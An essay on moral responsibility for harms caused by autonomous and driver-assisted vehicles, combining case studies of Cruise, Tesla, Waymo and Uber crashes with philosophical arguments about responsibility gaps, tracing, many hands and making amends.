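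After a collision, Cruise's software could make an emergency stop and keep the car where it was, or pull over to the outermost lane. Pulling over makes sense after a scrape along the side, because a car standing in a traffic lane may cause a second crash, but it is very dangerous if someone is under the car. The right choice therefore depended on the software classifying the collision correctly within moments of the impact.

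IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership* and Fortune (2024) allow the sequence to be put together:

1. Before anyone was hurt, the software had accurately detected and tracked both the woman and the car that was about to hit her.
2. The other car struck her and launched her in front of the taxi, which ran over her and stopped.
3. The software classified the impact as a side collision.
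4. That classification triggered the pull-over manoeuvre. The taxi set off again with the woman pinned underneath and dragged her about 20 feet.

Exponent identified three errors behind this, according to Carrier Management (2024). The software failed to detect where the woman was, misjudged which part of the car had hit her, and was wrong about where the car itself was. She survived with severe injuries.

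The pedestrian could do nothing to prevent the dragging, and the taxi had no driver who might have heard her or got out to look. A human driver who had just seen someone disappear beneath the bonnet would almost certainly not have moved the car to the side of the road. The human driver who hit her first caused the original collision, but the dragging was a separate event that followed from a response Cruise had programmed beforehand.

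The investigations reveal much more about what Cruise's staff did after the crash than about who designed the car's response to it. Koopman (2024), a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, describes the 109-page legal report as largely concerned with who knew what, and who told whom. The 86-page technical analysis is public only in redacted form. Public accounts of the two investigations do not identify who chose the pull-over manoeuvre or when they chose it.

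The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024) noticed that Quinn Emanuel's lawyers quoted Cruise's internal discussions at length in their report but included nothing about discussions at GM, Cruise's parent company. He also points out that the firm represents both companies. If GM executives had pressed Cruise to expand faster, or to slow down, readers of the report would not find out.

Some of what the public knows came out under pressure. In its early contacts with some regulators, Cruise mentioned that the car had stopped but not that it had then dragged the woman. Cruise stated that it commissioned the legal review after California suspended its driverless permits, partly over that omission. A California judge ordered the company to attach the lawyers' report to its settlement motion (Cruise, 2024). The MIT and Cornell race teams, by contrast, compared logs voluntarily.

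### Key Largo, 2019: a driver-assistance system on the wrong road

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot is a Level 2 system, which the driver has to supervise. McGee was distracted by his phone. He had set Autopilot to 45 mph but pressed the accelerator, which overrode the setting and took the car to 62 mph, according to CleanTechnica (2025). Where the road ended at a T-junction, the car went straight on and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, a student who was out stargazing, and seriously injured Dillon Angulo.

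Tesla let drivers switch Autopilot on anywhere, including roads it was not built to handle. Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* explains that the two-lane road in Key Largo was one of them. In June 2025 a federal judge, Beth Bloom, ruled that a jury could find this design decision to be a defect. Tesla could have limited where Autopilot would switch on, as Uber did in Tempe, where its software would start only on routes Uber had already mapped.

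The plaintiffs also objected to how Tesla checked that drivers were paying attention. WSHB, a law firm writing from the defence side, says the car relied mainly on steering torque, the force of the driver's hands on the wheel. A driver can keep a hand on the wheel while looking at a phone, so torque is a poor measure of whether they are watching the road. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) also lists the way the car triggered its collision warning and emergency braking as an alleged defect. McGee said he got no warning before the crash. The two sides disagreed about what the car should have done once he had overridden the speed setting.

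Tesla blamed the driver, McGee. Claims Journal's *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash* (2025) reports that the company has long said its features are for "fully attentive" drivers and do not make a car autonomous. McGee could have prevented the crash by looking up and braking, or by not speeding towards a junction while he dealt with his phone. The plaintiffs did not dispute that he was inattentive, and they had sued him separately and settled, according to Fortune (2025).

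Whether Tesla's decision made a difference depends on what McGee would have done without Autopilot. If he would have reached for his phone anyway, restricting the system to suitable roads would have saved nobody. If he took his eyes off the road because he thought the car could handle it, the decision matters a great deal. CarComplaints' *Benavides v. Tesla* quotes Bloom as saying that the design led drivers to "become complacent and over rely on Autopilot". But she was deciding whether the case should go to trial, not what caused the crash. She also threw out two claims, for defective manufacturing and negligent misrepresentation. A jury later found Tesla partly liable.

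The people standing by the parked vehicle had practically no chance to react. At 62 mph a car covers about 28 metres every second, and they had no reason to expect a car to run off the end of the road.

The accounts of the ruling attribute the decision to allow Autopilot on such roads to Tesla and don't identify anyone who made it. Marquette Law School notes that the same issue has come up in fatal Autopilot crashes since Joshua Brown's death in 2016, so the company had about three years to reconsider it before McGee's drive.

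### Austin, 2026: a wrong answer from Michigan

No one was hurt in the most recent of the four cases. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) is a preliminary account of a Waymo taxi passing a school bus in Austin, Texas, on the morning of 12 January 2026. The bus had stopped to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. Texas law requires traffic to stop in that situation.

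The empty taxi, coming the other way, was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars on the bus's side of the road then drove past the bus. The taxi's software sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, more than a thousand miles away. Another car went past before the assistant answered "No". The taxi then passed the bus while the stop arms were still out, and a car behind the taxi followed. Six vehicles passed the bus illegally, only one of them Waymo's.

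The car had been doing the right thing until a person gave it false information. The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause, and its account doesn't explain why the assistant answered wrongly. We can only guess whether the assistant had a poor view through the cameras, had very little time, or took the passing traffic as a sign that the bus's signals were off. It also isn't clear from the account who at Waymo wrote the question, or who decided that one person's "No" was enough to set a stopped car moving beside a school bus. That second design decision did the most to expose the students, because it left nothing to catch an assistant's mistake.

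Nobody was in the taxi to object. The bus driver had already used every signal the law provides. The students could watch for cars, but they would have seen one that had stopped for them and might reasonably have thought it safe to cross.

### What a remote assistant can and cannot do

Remote assistants can make up for some of what the makers failed to anticipate, but only if the car can wait for an answer. The Austin taxi was standing still, so there was time to ask. In Tempe, the software registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact, which is too little time for someone in another state even to read a question.

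Human review might have been more useful in the San Francisco crash. If Cruise had programmed its cars to stay still after any collision with a person until someone had looked through the cameras, the taxi might never have dragged the woman. But more cars would have blocked traffic after trivial bumps, and the software would still have had to recognise that it might have hit a person.

Assistants also deal with what happens after a crash. On 23 January 2026, eleven days after the Austin incident, a Waymo taxi going 17 mph hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. According to the Santa Monica Daily Press, the child had got out of a car in a queue and crossed quickly between two vehicles. The taxi braked before it hit her, and she had minor injuries. According to the NTSB, an assistant in Novi then called emergency services and later directed the car to move to the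 kerb. The child appeared too suddenly for an assistant to have prevented the collision by answering a question.

Unlike any programmer, the remote assistant in the Austin case was looking at the bus and could keep the car where it was. But the assistant saw only what the cameras sent and responded only to the software's prompt. The trade magazine School Bus Fleet reports that a US Senate investigation has raised concerns about how companies use remote assistants.

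### A fault that came back

The Austin incident was one of a series. CarComplaints' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* traces the fault to software that Waymo released on 20 August 2025. Cars running it would slow or stop for a school bus, then set off again too early. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which regulates vehicle safety, Waymo mentions features it had built in to keep its cars from impeding priority vehicles. A rule meant to keep the cars out of the way may have conflicted with the duty to wait.

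NHTSA opened an investigation in October after a Waymo taxi in Georgia failed to stop properly for a bus. Waymo updated the software on 17 November and said that its cars now did better than human drivers around school buses. The Austin school district then reported five more incidents that month, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). In December Waymo filed a formal recall covering 3,067 vehicles, which for software means an update. The wrong answer from Michigan came eight weeks after the November update. Correcting the cars' software could not have fully solved the problem if a remote assistant could still tell a correctly stopped car to go.

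On 9 November 2026, NHTSA announced that it was investigating whether the recall had worked. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the violations happened after Waymo said the fix was in place. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March 2026. The lack of citations is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than a count of how often the cars encountered a stopped bus and waited, because a citation requires somebody to record the violation and act on it.

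Waymo's record on school buses is also hard to compare with that of human drivers. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, estimates that it was perhaps ten times worse, but he calls this a back-of-the-envelope figure. People break this law too, mostly without a federal inquiry, and five other vehicles passed the bus on 12 January.

### Other cases up to late 2026

Waymo's taxis have been in several fatal crashes, but these are harder to connect to any design decision. The Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) mentions a pile-up in San Francisco, a motorcyclist in Arizona who hit a Waymo in 2025, and a pedestrian killed in Dallas in August 2026. Waymo did not appear to be at fault in any of them. Many of its reported crashes in Los Angeles County in 2026 happened while the taxi was stationary.

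Other failures in 2026 look more like the four cases. Waymo recalled cars after several drove into flooded streets, and Amazon's Zoox recalled more than a hundred because they failed to identify smoke, after one drove into an active emergency. Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* also describes a malfunction in Wuhan, China, that stopped at least 100 driverless taxis in the road. In each case, the software met a situation its makers had not prepared it for well enough. The public accounts include little about who judged the software ready.

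### The four cases compared

| Case | Earlier decision | Who took it, and when | What the user or staff could have done | What the bystanders could have done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tempe, 2018 | No crossing goal for pedestrians away from crossings; one-second wait before hard braking; Volvo's emergency brake off; one operator instead of two | Uber's Advanced Technologies Group; staffing cut in September–October 2017, other dates unclear; no individual identified | The operator could have watched the road and braked | Used the crossing or waited |
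| San Francisco, 2023 | Pull over after a side collision | Cruise; date unclear; no individual identified | Nobody was driving | Nothing, once the other car had hit her |
| Key Largo, 2019 | Autopilot available on roads it was not built for; attention checks based on steering force | Tesla, before April 2019; no individual identified | The driver could have looked up and braked | Practically nothing |
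| Austin, 2026 | A remote assistant's answer could set a stopped car moving | Waymo; date unclear; no individual identified | The assistant could have answered "Yes" | Watched for cars |

The missing names don't prove that anyone is hiding them, because none of the inquiries set out mainly to learn who made the original decision and why. The NTSB wants to prevent the next crash, and for that purpose the lack of a safety manager at Uber matters more than who failed to appoint one. In a product case like the one in Florida, the plaintiffs have to show that the design was defective, which they can do without identifying the designer. Cruise's lawyers were investigating what the company had told regulators.

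### What users agree to, and what bystanders don't

Companies that run driverless taxis typically ask riders to accept terms of service in an app before the first trip. These terms often limit what the company owes if something goes wrong, or require disputes to go to private arbitration. They don't normally describe what the car does after a side collision or how long it waits before braking hard. A rider who accepts them agrees to let the system drive and leaves these design decisions to the company.

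That may be a fair bargain, since a rider gets a trip in return for the risk and can take a bus instead. Airline passengers don't know much about the autopilot either. But this consent is only as good as the impression the company gives of the risk, and the Key Largo case shows how that impression can mislead. Tesla had put warnings in the owner's manual, which McGee could read on the car's touchscreen. Bloom thought that a driver might find them hard to read there, and that the name "Autopilot" could suggest the car was more capable than it was. A driver might formally have accepted a duty to supervise the car and still have believed, because of the name, that he hardly needed to.

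Uber's operator was in a different position because she was an employee. Her job banned phone use, and trainers went over the ban in the first week, though staff never signed or received a separate copy of the policy. When she started, each car carried two people, but the company cut that to one during her training. Her agreement to do the job is therefore weak evidence that she accepted the risks of doing it alone.

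Bystanders have not agreed to any terms. A contract binds only the people who make it, and Herzberg had none with Uber, nor Benavides with Tesla. One can object that nobody consents to human drivers either, since anyone who walks along a street is exposed to strangers who may be tired, drunk or looking at their phones. If driverless cars are safer, bystanders benefit without being asked. Engadget reports that Waymo's taxis have roughly 65 percent fewer crashes than human drivers, citing the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that insurers fund.

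This is a strong argument for a service with a good record, if the figures are accurate. It is much weaker for Uber's car in 2018, which was on the road for testing because it wasn't ready yet. Herzberg bore part of the risk of an experiment, and any benefit would have gone to other people later. Matthew Raifman, who studies autonomous vehicles at the University of California, Berkeley, told the Los Angeles Times that Californians were still taking on "a lot of that trial and error". A service can also reduce crashes overall while increasing the risk to a particular group, such as children at bus stops if its cars are worse than people at stopping for school buses.

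Since companies can't ask every pedestrian, public officials might give or refuse permission on everyone's behalf. Arizona officials gave it with little scrutiny. A 2015 order from the governor let companies test without applying to the state's transport department. A new order, issued 17 days before Herzberg's death, required companies with a person in the car to follow existing laws and rules, but added no other safety requirements. Before the cars went out, no state official had to review Uber's braking delay or its decision to remove the second operator.

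The Austin school district made the clearest attempt to refuse a risk on bystanders' behalf. It had counted 19 illegal passes, and its letter described one in which a student was still in the road, Government Technology reports. The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the streets while children were travelling to and from school. On 24 November 2025 an NHTSA official emailed Waymo to ask whether it had done so or planned to (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo refused the district's request, according to Audacy. The taxi that passed the bus on 12 January did so at about 7:55 a.m., while the students were getting on.

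## Are the makers morally responsible for harm they did not foresee?

As far as anyone knows, nobody at Uber, Cruise, Tesla or Waymo meant to endanger the bystanders in those four cases. The makers could say that they were not controlling the cars at the time and did not know the particular harm was coming. That is a serious defence, because most philosophers think moral responsibility requires both control and knowledge.

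*Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability* (Coeckelbergh 2019) traces both conditions to Aristotle. The action must originate in the person, who must act voluntarily and know what she is doing. Philosophers disagree about the details, and *Mind the Gap* (Goetze 2022) sets out several versions. Some think that a person controls an outcome only if she intended it. If they are right, the engineer in the invented taxi case had no control over the broken hip, because she never intended to injure anyone. John Fischer and Mark Ravizza require only that a person's behaviour comes from her own mental processes and that these respond to moral reasons. By that standard the engineer clearly controlled her choice of 0.8, but it is less clear that she therefore controlled an injury that happened three years later.

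The knowledge required for moral responsibility usually includes what a person should have known. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, a 2025 handbook chapter, gives the example of a driver who runs a red light without knowing that it is forbidden. She is still responsible, because drivers have a duty to know the rules. In Goetze's summary, Michael Zimmerman thinks ignorance does excuse people, unless it resulted from something they did earlier and knew to be wrong. George Sher thinks people can be responsible if their ignorance came from their own beliefs, desires and dispositions. Zimmerman would excuse an engineer who never wondered how well the taxi detects wheelchair users at night and had never knowingly done careless work, but Sher probably wouldn't.

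### Matthias's argument about learning machines

Andreas Matthias, a computer programmer who became a philosopher, introduced the idea of a responsibility gap in a 2004 article. The legal scholar John Danaher, quoted by The Irish Times (2023), calls it "an obscure article in an obscure journal".

With an ordinary machine, according to Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, responsibility follows control. The operating manual tells the operator what the machine will do, and by using it as described the operator accepts responsibility for the results. Even a candle has an unwritten manual. Someone who burns down his house while using a candle in the normal way is responsible himself, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. Matthias thinks learning machines break this arrangement. His argument runs roughly as follows:

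1. It is fair to hold a person responsible for what a machine does only if that person has enough control over it, which includes knowing the relevant facts and having a real choice.
2. A learning machine changes some of the rules by which it acts while it is in use.
3. The manufacturer therefore cannot predict or prevent what it does in a particular situation.
4. The operator cannot do so either.
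5. So for some of the machine's actions, there is nobody whom it is fair to hold responsible.

Matthias thinks giving up such machines is unrealistic, so society will have to face the gap.

One of his examples is a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an expensive meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that average waiting times will eventually reach a minimum, but it could not have predicted this wait. The wait was not necessarily a defect either, because a machine that learns by trial and error has to make errors. Older automatic lifts, which seemed to leave no gap in responsibility, did not learn.

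Another example fits the argument less well. A program looks for lung cancer in places that have no experienced pathologist. Its programmer has made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, which also means more false alarms, and Matthias thinks it would be unjust to hold him responsible for those. That may be right, but the programmer had control over the false alarms. He knew there would be more and accepted them for a good reason. He is responsible for a justified decision, and so is the taxi's engineer if she had good grounds for choosing 0.8.

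Matthias also concedes in a footnote that the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warnings. He calls this a different point, but it is close to the main one for driverless cars, because a developer that cannot predict what its car will do in each situation can still decide whether to put the car on the road.

Step 2 also describes a different kind of machine from most self-driving cars on the road. The public accounts of the four crashes and near misses don't describe any car that rewrote its own rules while driving. Developers generally train their models before releasing them, and Goetze points out that the professionals judge when the training is complete. Matthias is more convincing when he calls neural networks black boxes, whose makers have to test them to find out what they have learned. That makes individual errors hard to predict, but testing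 can still show that a car often brakes late for people who step out from between vans.

### Sparrow's argument about weapons

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It has made no targeting error. Perhaps it calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources, or acted to avenge other robots. A human pilot who did this would face war crimes charges, so Sparrow asks who should be tried when the aircraft acts on its own.

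Sparrow considers whether the programmers, the commanding officer or the machine itself could be responsible for deaths caused by an autonomous weapon. The programmers cannot fully predict or control what the weapon will do. The officer's orders do not determine its actions either, so we would sometimes be blaming him for something outside his control. Nobody can punish the machine. Sparrow thinks that fighting a just war requires someone to be responsible for the deaths, so he concludes that using such weapons would be wrong.

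Sparrow relies on a stronger premise than Matthias does, namely that when an agent acts autonomously, from ends of its own, nobody else can be responsible for what it does. Sparrow leaves open whether any machine will be autonomous in this sense. Today's driving systems are not obviously so, since they follow routes passengers choose and are designed to meet targets their makers set.

Without that premise, unpredictability is a much weaker excuse. Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, imagines someone who uses a dangerous device that runs on a randomising algorithm. The user can't predict or control the device, but he is responsible for the harm because he knew this when he chose to use it.

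Sparrow cares about the gap because he thinks grieving relatives are entitled to know who was responsible for a death and what their reasons were. That reason does apply to roads, since a pedestrian's family surely has as strong a claim to know as a soldier's.

### Responsibility for a decision made years ago

At the moment of a crash, a drunk driver may lack both control and knowledge because he is too impaired to brake in time or even to notice the person in front of him. Hardly anyone excuses him, because he chose to drink when he knew he would be driving. Philosophers call this tracing, which means grounding responsibility for a later harm in an earlier choice that led to it. If tracing works, the engineer's responsibility depends on what she controlled and could foresee when she made her decision, so the three years between that decision and the crash don't excuse her.

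In 2005 the philosopher Manuel Vargas objected to tracing, the idea that people can be blamed for a later harm because of an earlier choice that led to it. He argued that people often could not have foreseen the harm when they made the choice. One of his examples is Jeff, a manager who lays off employees callously. Jeff is callous because as a teenager he deliberately turned himself into a jerk to become more popular. Most people would blame the adult Jeff, but the teenager could hardly have foreseen the layoffs. So it seems tracing can't explain why they are right to blame him.

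Fischer and Neal Tognazzini replied in 2009 that young Jeff only needed to foresee that becoming a jerk would lead him to treat people badly, not the layoffs themselves. A teenager could foresee that much without much difficulty.

This reply seems right, but whether a harm was foreseeable depends largely on how broadly one describes it. Anyone who builds a car can foresee that it may hurt someone, but not that it will hurt this man beside this van. A useful description lies between these two and should probably mention what made the choice more likely to cause harm, since the person could have taken that into account. For the engineer, the description might be "the car will brake too late for someone who steps into the road". She could easily foresee that, so Vargas's objection doesn't help her much.

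Not foreseeing the harm may excuse other makers more. An engineer who chooses training recordings can foresee that the model will do worse with people who rarely appear in them, even if she never thinks of wheelchair users in particular. The Cruise taxi that dragged a woman is a harder case. Its makers could foresee that the software would sometimes misjudge a collision, and that pulling over with someone under the car would be terrible. Whether they should have foreseen that the first could lead to the second depends partly on how often they knew the software made such mistakes, which isn't in the public accounts.

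Even when tracing works, it does not show that the earlier choice was wrong. The drunk driver had no good reason to take the risk, but the engineer may have had one. There were more false alarms at 0.6, and braking hard for a false alarm can injure passengers or cause a rear-end crash. If she carefully weighed these dangers against the risk to pedestrians and found 0.8 safer, she is responsible for the choice but not to blame for it. If she raised the number because passengers complained about jerky rides, without checking how the change would affect pedestrians, she is to blame, however long ago she did it.

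### After the engineer leaves

Suppose 0.8 was the best choice on the evidence the engineer had. Over the next two years, the taxis record thirty near misses in which they would have braked in good time at 0.6. The engineer has left and never sees these records. The managers who approve the next release have seen them or should have. They can change the number and have evidence that it needs changing, so they meet both conditions without any tracing.

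The engineer remains responsible for her original choice, but as evidence against that choice builds up, the harm is due less to her and more to the company's decision to keep it. If she realises years later that she made a mistake, she might have a duty to warn the company, even though she can no longer fix it herself.

A later programmer who finds an unexplained 0.8 in the code has a better excuse for not understanding it than for not asking about it. Good records matter because, as Coeckelbergh points out, complex software often has a long history, in which many developers work on different parts at different times and the software may move between organisations. The data also have a history of people collecting, selecting and processing them. If nobody has recorded this history, someone may well be responsible, but it will be hard to find out who.

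Being able to update the software also makes it harder for the makers to plead ignorance. After regulators and the Austin school district complained about Waymo's cars passing school buses, nobody at Waymo could say that another such software failure was unforeseeable. They could say only that they had tried to fix the problem and had reason to think the fix would work.

### Many hands

Coeckelbergh suggests that responsibility for the Tempe crash might lie with the software developers, the car's manufacturer, Uber, the person in the car, the pedestrian or the state of Arizona, or with several of them. The software developers alone may be a large group. He also raises the problem of "many things", since a crash can result from a faulty sensor interacting with software that would otherwise have worked.

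The 2025 handbook chapter argues that the involvement of many people does not mean that nobody is responsible. Its example is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge, Belgium, on 6 March 1987, killing nearly 200 people. The crew had left the doors open, the man who should have closed them was asleep, and nobody had checked. The ship was also unstable, and the water that got in shifted the cargo. Several people were responsible, and the difficulty was working out each person's share.

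That describes the ferry well, where several people plainly failed to do their jobs. But harm can also come from choices that were each reasonable. Suppose the engineer chose 0.8 when the taxi updated its estimate twenty times a second. Another team later cut the rate to five to save computing power, after checking that the car still drove smoothly. Neither team knew what the other was relying on, and together their choices made the taxi brake too late. The 2007 collision between the MIT and Cornell robots was a little like this, although MIT's engineers had some warning that slow vehicles could confuse their software.

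In the taxi company example, the next question is whose job it was to check how the two changes worked together. If someone had that job and neglected it, she is responsible. If nobody had it, the managers who organised the work that way probably are. Uber, for instance, had no dedicated safety manager, but that hardly excuses the people who could have hired one. When many people contribute to a harm, someone is almost always responsible, but it is often the managers rather than the engineers, and sometimes the company as a whole.

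In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability in computing:

- Many people contribute to a system, so each can point to the others.
- Programmers regard bugs as inevitable, so the harm they cause looks like bad luck.
- People blame the computer and stop looking for a human who made a mistake.
- Companies claim ownership of their software but disclaim responsibility for what it does.

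A driverless car company may say that "the software misclassified the object", which is true but leaves out who decided how the software should treat an object it could not classify. Bugs are probably inevitable in a large program, but someone might have been able to catch a particular one.

Goetze quotes an earlier article by Nissenbaum, which describes "an intricate web of causes and decisions", as support for the view that nobody is clearly to blame. But the barriers she describes mostly make it hard to find out who should answer, and people can remove some of them. She recommended clear standards of care for people who write software, and strict liability for producers of defective consumer software.

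### Is anyone in control of the car?

In February 2016 one of Google's test cars hit a bus in Mountain View, California. No one was hurt, and Google admitted that "we clearly bear some responsibility". That May, a driver using Tesla's Autopilot died when his car hit a truck. Tesla described the customer as "always in control and responsible". Nyholm uses both cases to argue against responsibility gaps.

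Nyholm rejects Matthias's steps 3 and 4 for cars because he thinks they act under human supervision. A driverless car pursues a goal and follows traffic rules, but people set the goal and the rules, and someone can stop or change the car if they don't like how it drives. Nyholm compares the car to a child who robs a bank on an adult's orders while the adult watches. The child may do most of the work, but the adult is responsible. If a company monitors its cars and updates them to match its own view of good driving, he thinks the people who make and update them are the main ones responsible.

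Nyholm acknowledges that it can be hard to divide responsibility between a car's owner, who chooses where to go, and the company, which determines how the car gets there. He suggests asking, among other things, who can stop the car, whose preferences its driving style reflects, and who understands how it works. For the invented taxi, the answer to most of these questions is the company.

His argument is convincing about a fleet over several months, but less so about a single half-second. The company's engineers can change how its taxis brake next week, but they can't step in while the man is in the road. The comparison with the bank robbery therefore fits a known fault better than a new one. An adult who watches a robbery for ten minutes and does nothing is plainly responsible for it, but one who looks away for half a second while a child does something unexpected may not be.

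Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven wanted designers to deal with this problem before anyone is hurt. Their 2018 account of "meaningful human control", an idea from the debate over autonomous weapons, sets two conditions. The system must respond to the moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. At least one of those people must also understand what the system can do and recognise that others may rightly hold her responsible for its effects. Neither condition requires a person to steer or press a button.

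The invented taxi might fail the first condition if it prioritizes a smooth ride over avoiding a probable pedestrian. The Uber car in Tempe plausibly failed the second. The operator knew that her job was to prevent a crash, but there is no sign that she knew how the software treated people crossing the road outside a crosswalk. Some engineers must have known that, but perhaps none of them expected to answer for a death. If both conditions were met, someone would have understood the risk and agreed to answer for it, though there might still be crashes for which nobody was to blame.

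### Responsibility without control at the time

Another way to resist Matthias is to reject his step 1. The 2025 handbook chapter describes a man with epilepsy who knows he could have a seizure while driving but drives anyway, has one and injures a cyclist. The chapter concludes that he is responsible, even though he can't control the car during the seizure, and that people who use autonomous machines are responsible in the same way. They can foresee the kinds of accident that may happen, even if they can't foresee when.

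This is a good argument against requiring control at the moment of harm, but it is less convincing as support for the chapter's claim that the car's occupant is the most obvious culprit. The man with epilepsy knows more about his seizures than almost anyone else, whereas a passenger in a driverless taxi knows far less than the developer about how it fails. If knowing the risk makes people responsible, the makers should usually be the first held responsible.

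In *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, Porter (2021) treats the use of an autonomous machine as a form of delegation. In one of her examples, a woman called Jacinta is riding in her self-driving car when a child runs out from behind parked vehicles. Striped shadows from the trees delay the sensors, and by the time the car asks Jacinta to take over, it is too late to avoid hitting the child. Porter thinks responsibility traces back to the people who decided to delegate the driving, including Jacinta and the people who designed and approved the car, even if they neither controlled nor foresaw what the car then did.

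Porter thinks this makes the harm attributable to them, so it is appropriate to judge them for it. To be blameworthy, they must also have been negligent or have used the machine for a reason that did not justify the risk it imposed on others. This test is useful for judging the 0.8. Preventing crashes from behind might justify a slightly higher risk to pedestrians, but preventing spilled coffee would not.

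Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin, whose argument Nyholm summarises, also focus on users. They worry that making manufacturers answer for crashes would discourage them from building cars that could save lives. They also think it would be unfair to expect users to watch the road for accidents that hardly ever happen, or to blame only the unlucky users whose cars hit someone, since everyone who uses such a car takes the same risk. They conclude that users should share responsibility as a group, through a tax or compulsory insurance.

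This is a reasonable way to spread the cost, but nobody would have to explain the 0.8. The worry about discouraging manufacturers is also a reason to limit what they pay, and has no bearing on whether they did anything wrong.

Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke (2023), in *Responsibility Before Freedom*, would hold the individual user responsible. They argue that anyone with a right to act freely in society must also respect that right in others and be open to blame for violating it. A machine can't have that duty, so when it acts freely, it uses a right lent by its user, who takes on the responsibility before it acts. This makes some sense when a man sends his own car to collect his shopping. With a driverless taxi, though, the company puts the car on the road to make money, and the passenger only asks for a ride. By the same reasoning, the company has lent the car the right to act.

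In *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?*, Kauppinen separates responsibility for a risk from blame. He borrows an example from the philosopher Jeff McMahan in which a careful driver loses control of a well-maintained car through a freak accident. The driver deserves no criticism, but he chose to do something he knew could endanger others. If either he or an innocent pedestrian must be hurt, it is fairer for the driver to be hurt. Kauppinen concludes that designers should, by default, program cars to put more of the risk on the user than on an innocent outsider.

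The default would change if the pedestrian had recklessly created the danger. Kauppinen recognises that software is worse than people at telling recklessness from bad luck. His argument can help the makers design the car, but it doesn't settle whether they are responsible when the design fails.

### Making amends without being at fault

Goetze accepts that there may be nobody to blame when an autonomous system causes harm, but he thinks its makers still owe the victims something. If a child pours hot gravy over a cousin at dinner, we expect the parents to apologise and help clean up, even if they did nothing wrong. Similarly, in Bernard Williams's example, a lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. It would be strange, and rather chilling, if the driver felt no worse than a bystander.

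Goetze calls this connection moral entanglement, which arises when it is unclear where one person's agency ends and that of another person or thing begins. Engineers are entangled with a driving system because they chose its training data, set its targets and decided when it was ready. When the system hurts someone, they should apologise, explain what happened, help to make amends and change the system to prevent the same harm from happening again, even if nobody has proved that they were negligent.

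This seems to describe decent behaviour after a crash quite well, and it gives the injured man a claim to an explanation whether or not anyone was at fault. Goetze's account of how much people owe is harder to accept. He thinks the duty is stronger when the connection matters more to a person's identity. An engineer who loves her work would then owe the man more than a colleague who made the same choice but only cared about the salary. A better basis for the duty would be how much each of them shaped the system and what they can still explain or repair.

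By that standard, the engineer who left might owe the man an honest account of why she chose 0.8, and the company would owe him most of the rest. In practice, a confidentiality agreement may prevent her from explaining, and the company's lawyers may advise against apologising. These obstacles are serious, but they don't remove the duty.

### Does it matter if nobody is to blame?

In 2016 Danaher identified a "retribution gap". When someone suffers harm, people usually want to punish whoever did it. If a robot did it, they may find that the robot can't be punished in any meaningful sense and that no human deserves to be. Nyholm notes that a tax or an insurance scheme would probably leave many of them dissatisfied. One danger is that they will punish someone who doesn't deserve it.

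Peter Königs, as Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke summarise his view, finds it unclear when such gaps occur and why they would be morally important if they did. The 2025 handbook chapter makes a similar case by looking at what blame is for. If blame is meant to prevent more harm, an engineer can sometimes do that by fixing the software, without anyone being punished. If it is meant to show respect for the victim, a society can do that in other ways, such as a funeral.

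The point about prevention is partly right, since the injured man gains little from the engineer's punishment if the company has already corrected the threshold. But somebody has to notice the fault and have a reason to spend money fixing it, and a company that never has to answer for its mistakes may be slow to do so. The funeral is a weaker substitute because, although it can honour a dead woman, her family won't learn from it why the car didn't brake.

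Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci divide the responsibility gap into four, according to what is missing. In a culpability gap, nobody deserves blame. In a moral accountability gap, people can't explain to those affected what part they played in what happened. In a public accountability gap, officials or companies can't give the public a proper explanation. In an active responsibility gap, the people who could prevent harm don't see doing so as their job.

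Any of these gaps in responsibility could arise without the others in the case of the invented taxi. If the engineer chose well, nobody may be culpable. If she left no notes, her successors may be unable to tell the man why she chose 0.8. The company might explain the choice to him in a private settlement and tell the public nothing. If each team assumed that another was watching the near misses, nobody took active responsibility for them.

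Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke worry that so many distinctions will confuse the debate, since people just want to know whom to blame. Some do, but an injured person may want an explanation even more than a culprit. Only the gap in culpability seems impossible to close when everyone has acted well. The other three gaps depend on records, rules and how companies organise their work.

### Harms that may still have nobody responsible

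Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, describe a case in which there might be nobody left to hold responsible. An AI program earns enough money to pay for its own servers, keeps running for years after its owner dies, and then harms someone. They suggest giving such programs a limited legal status, much as maritime law lets a court seize a ship when its owner is out of reach.

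Driverless taxis are not like this, because a company has to maintain and charge them. A privately owned car might come closer if its developer went bankrupt and nobody could update it any more, but its owner could still stop using it.

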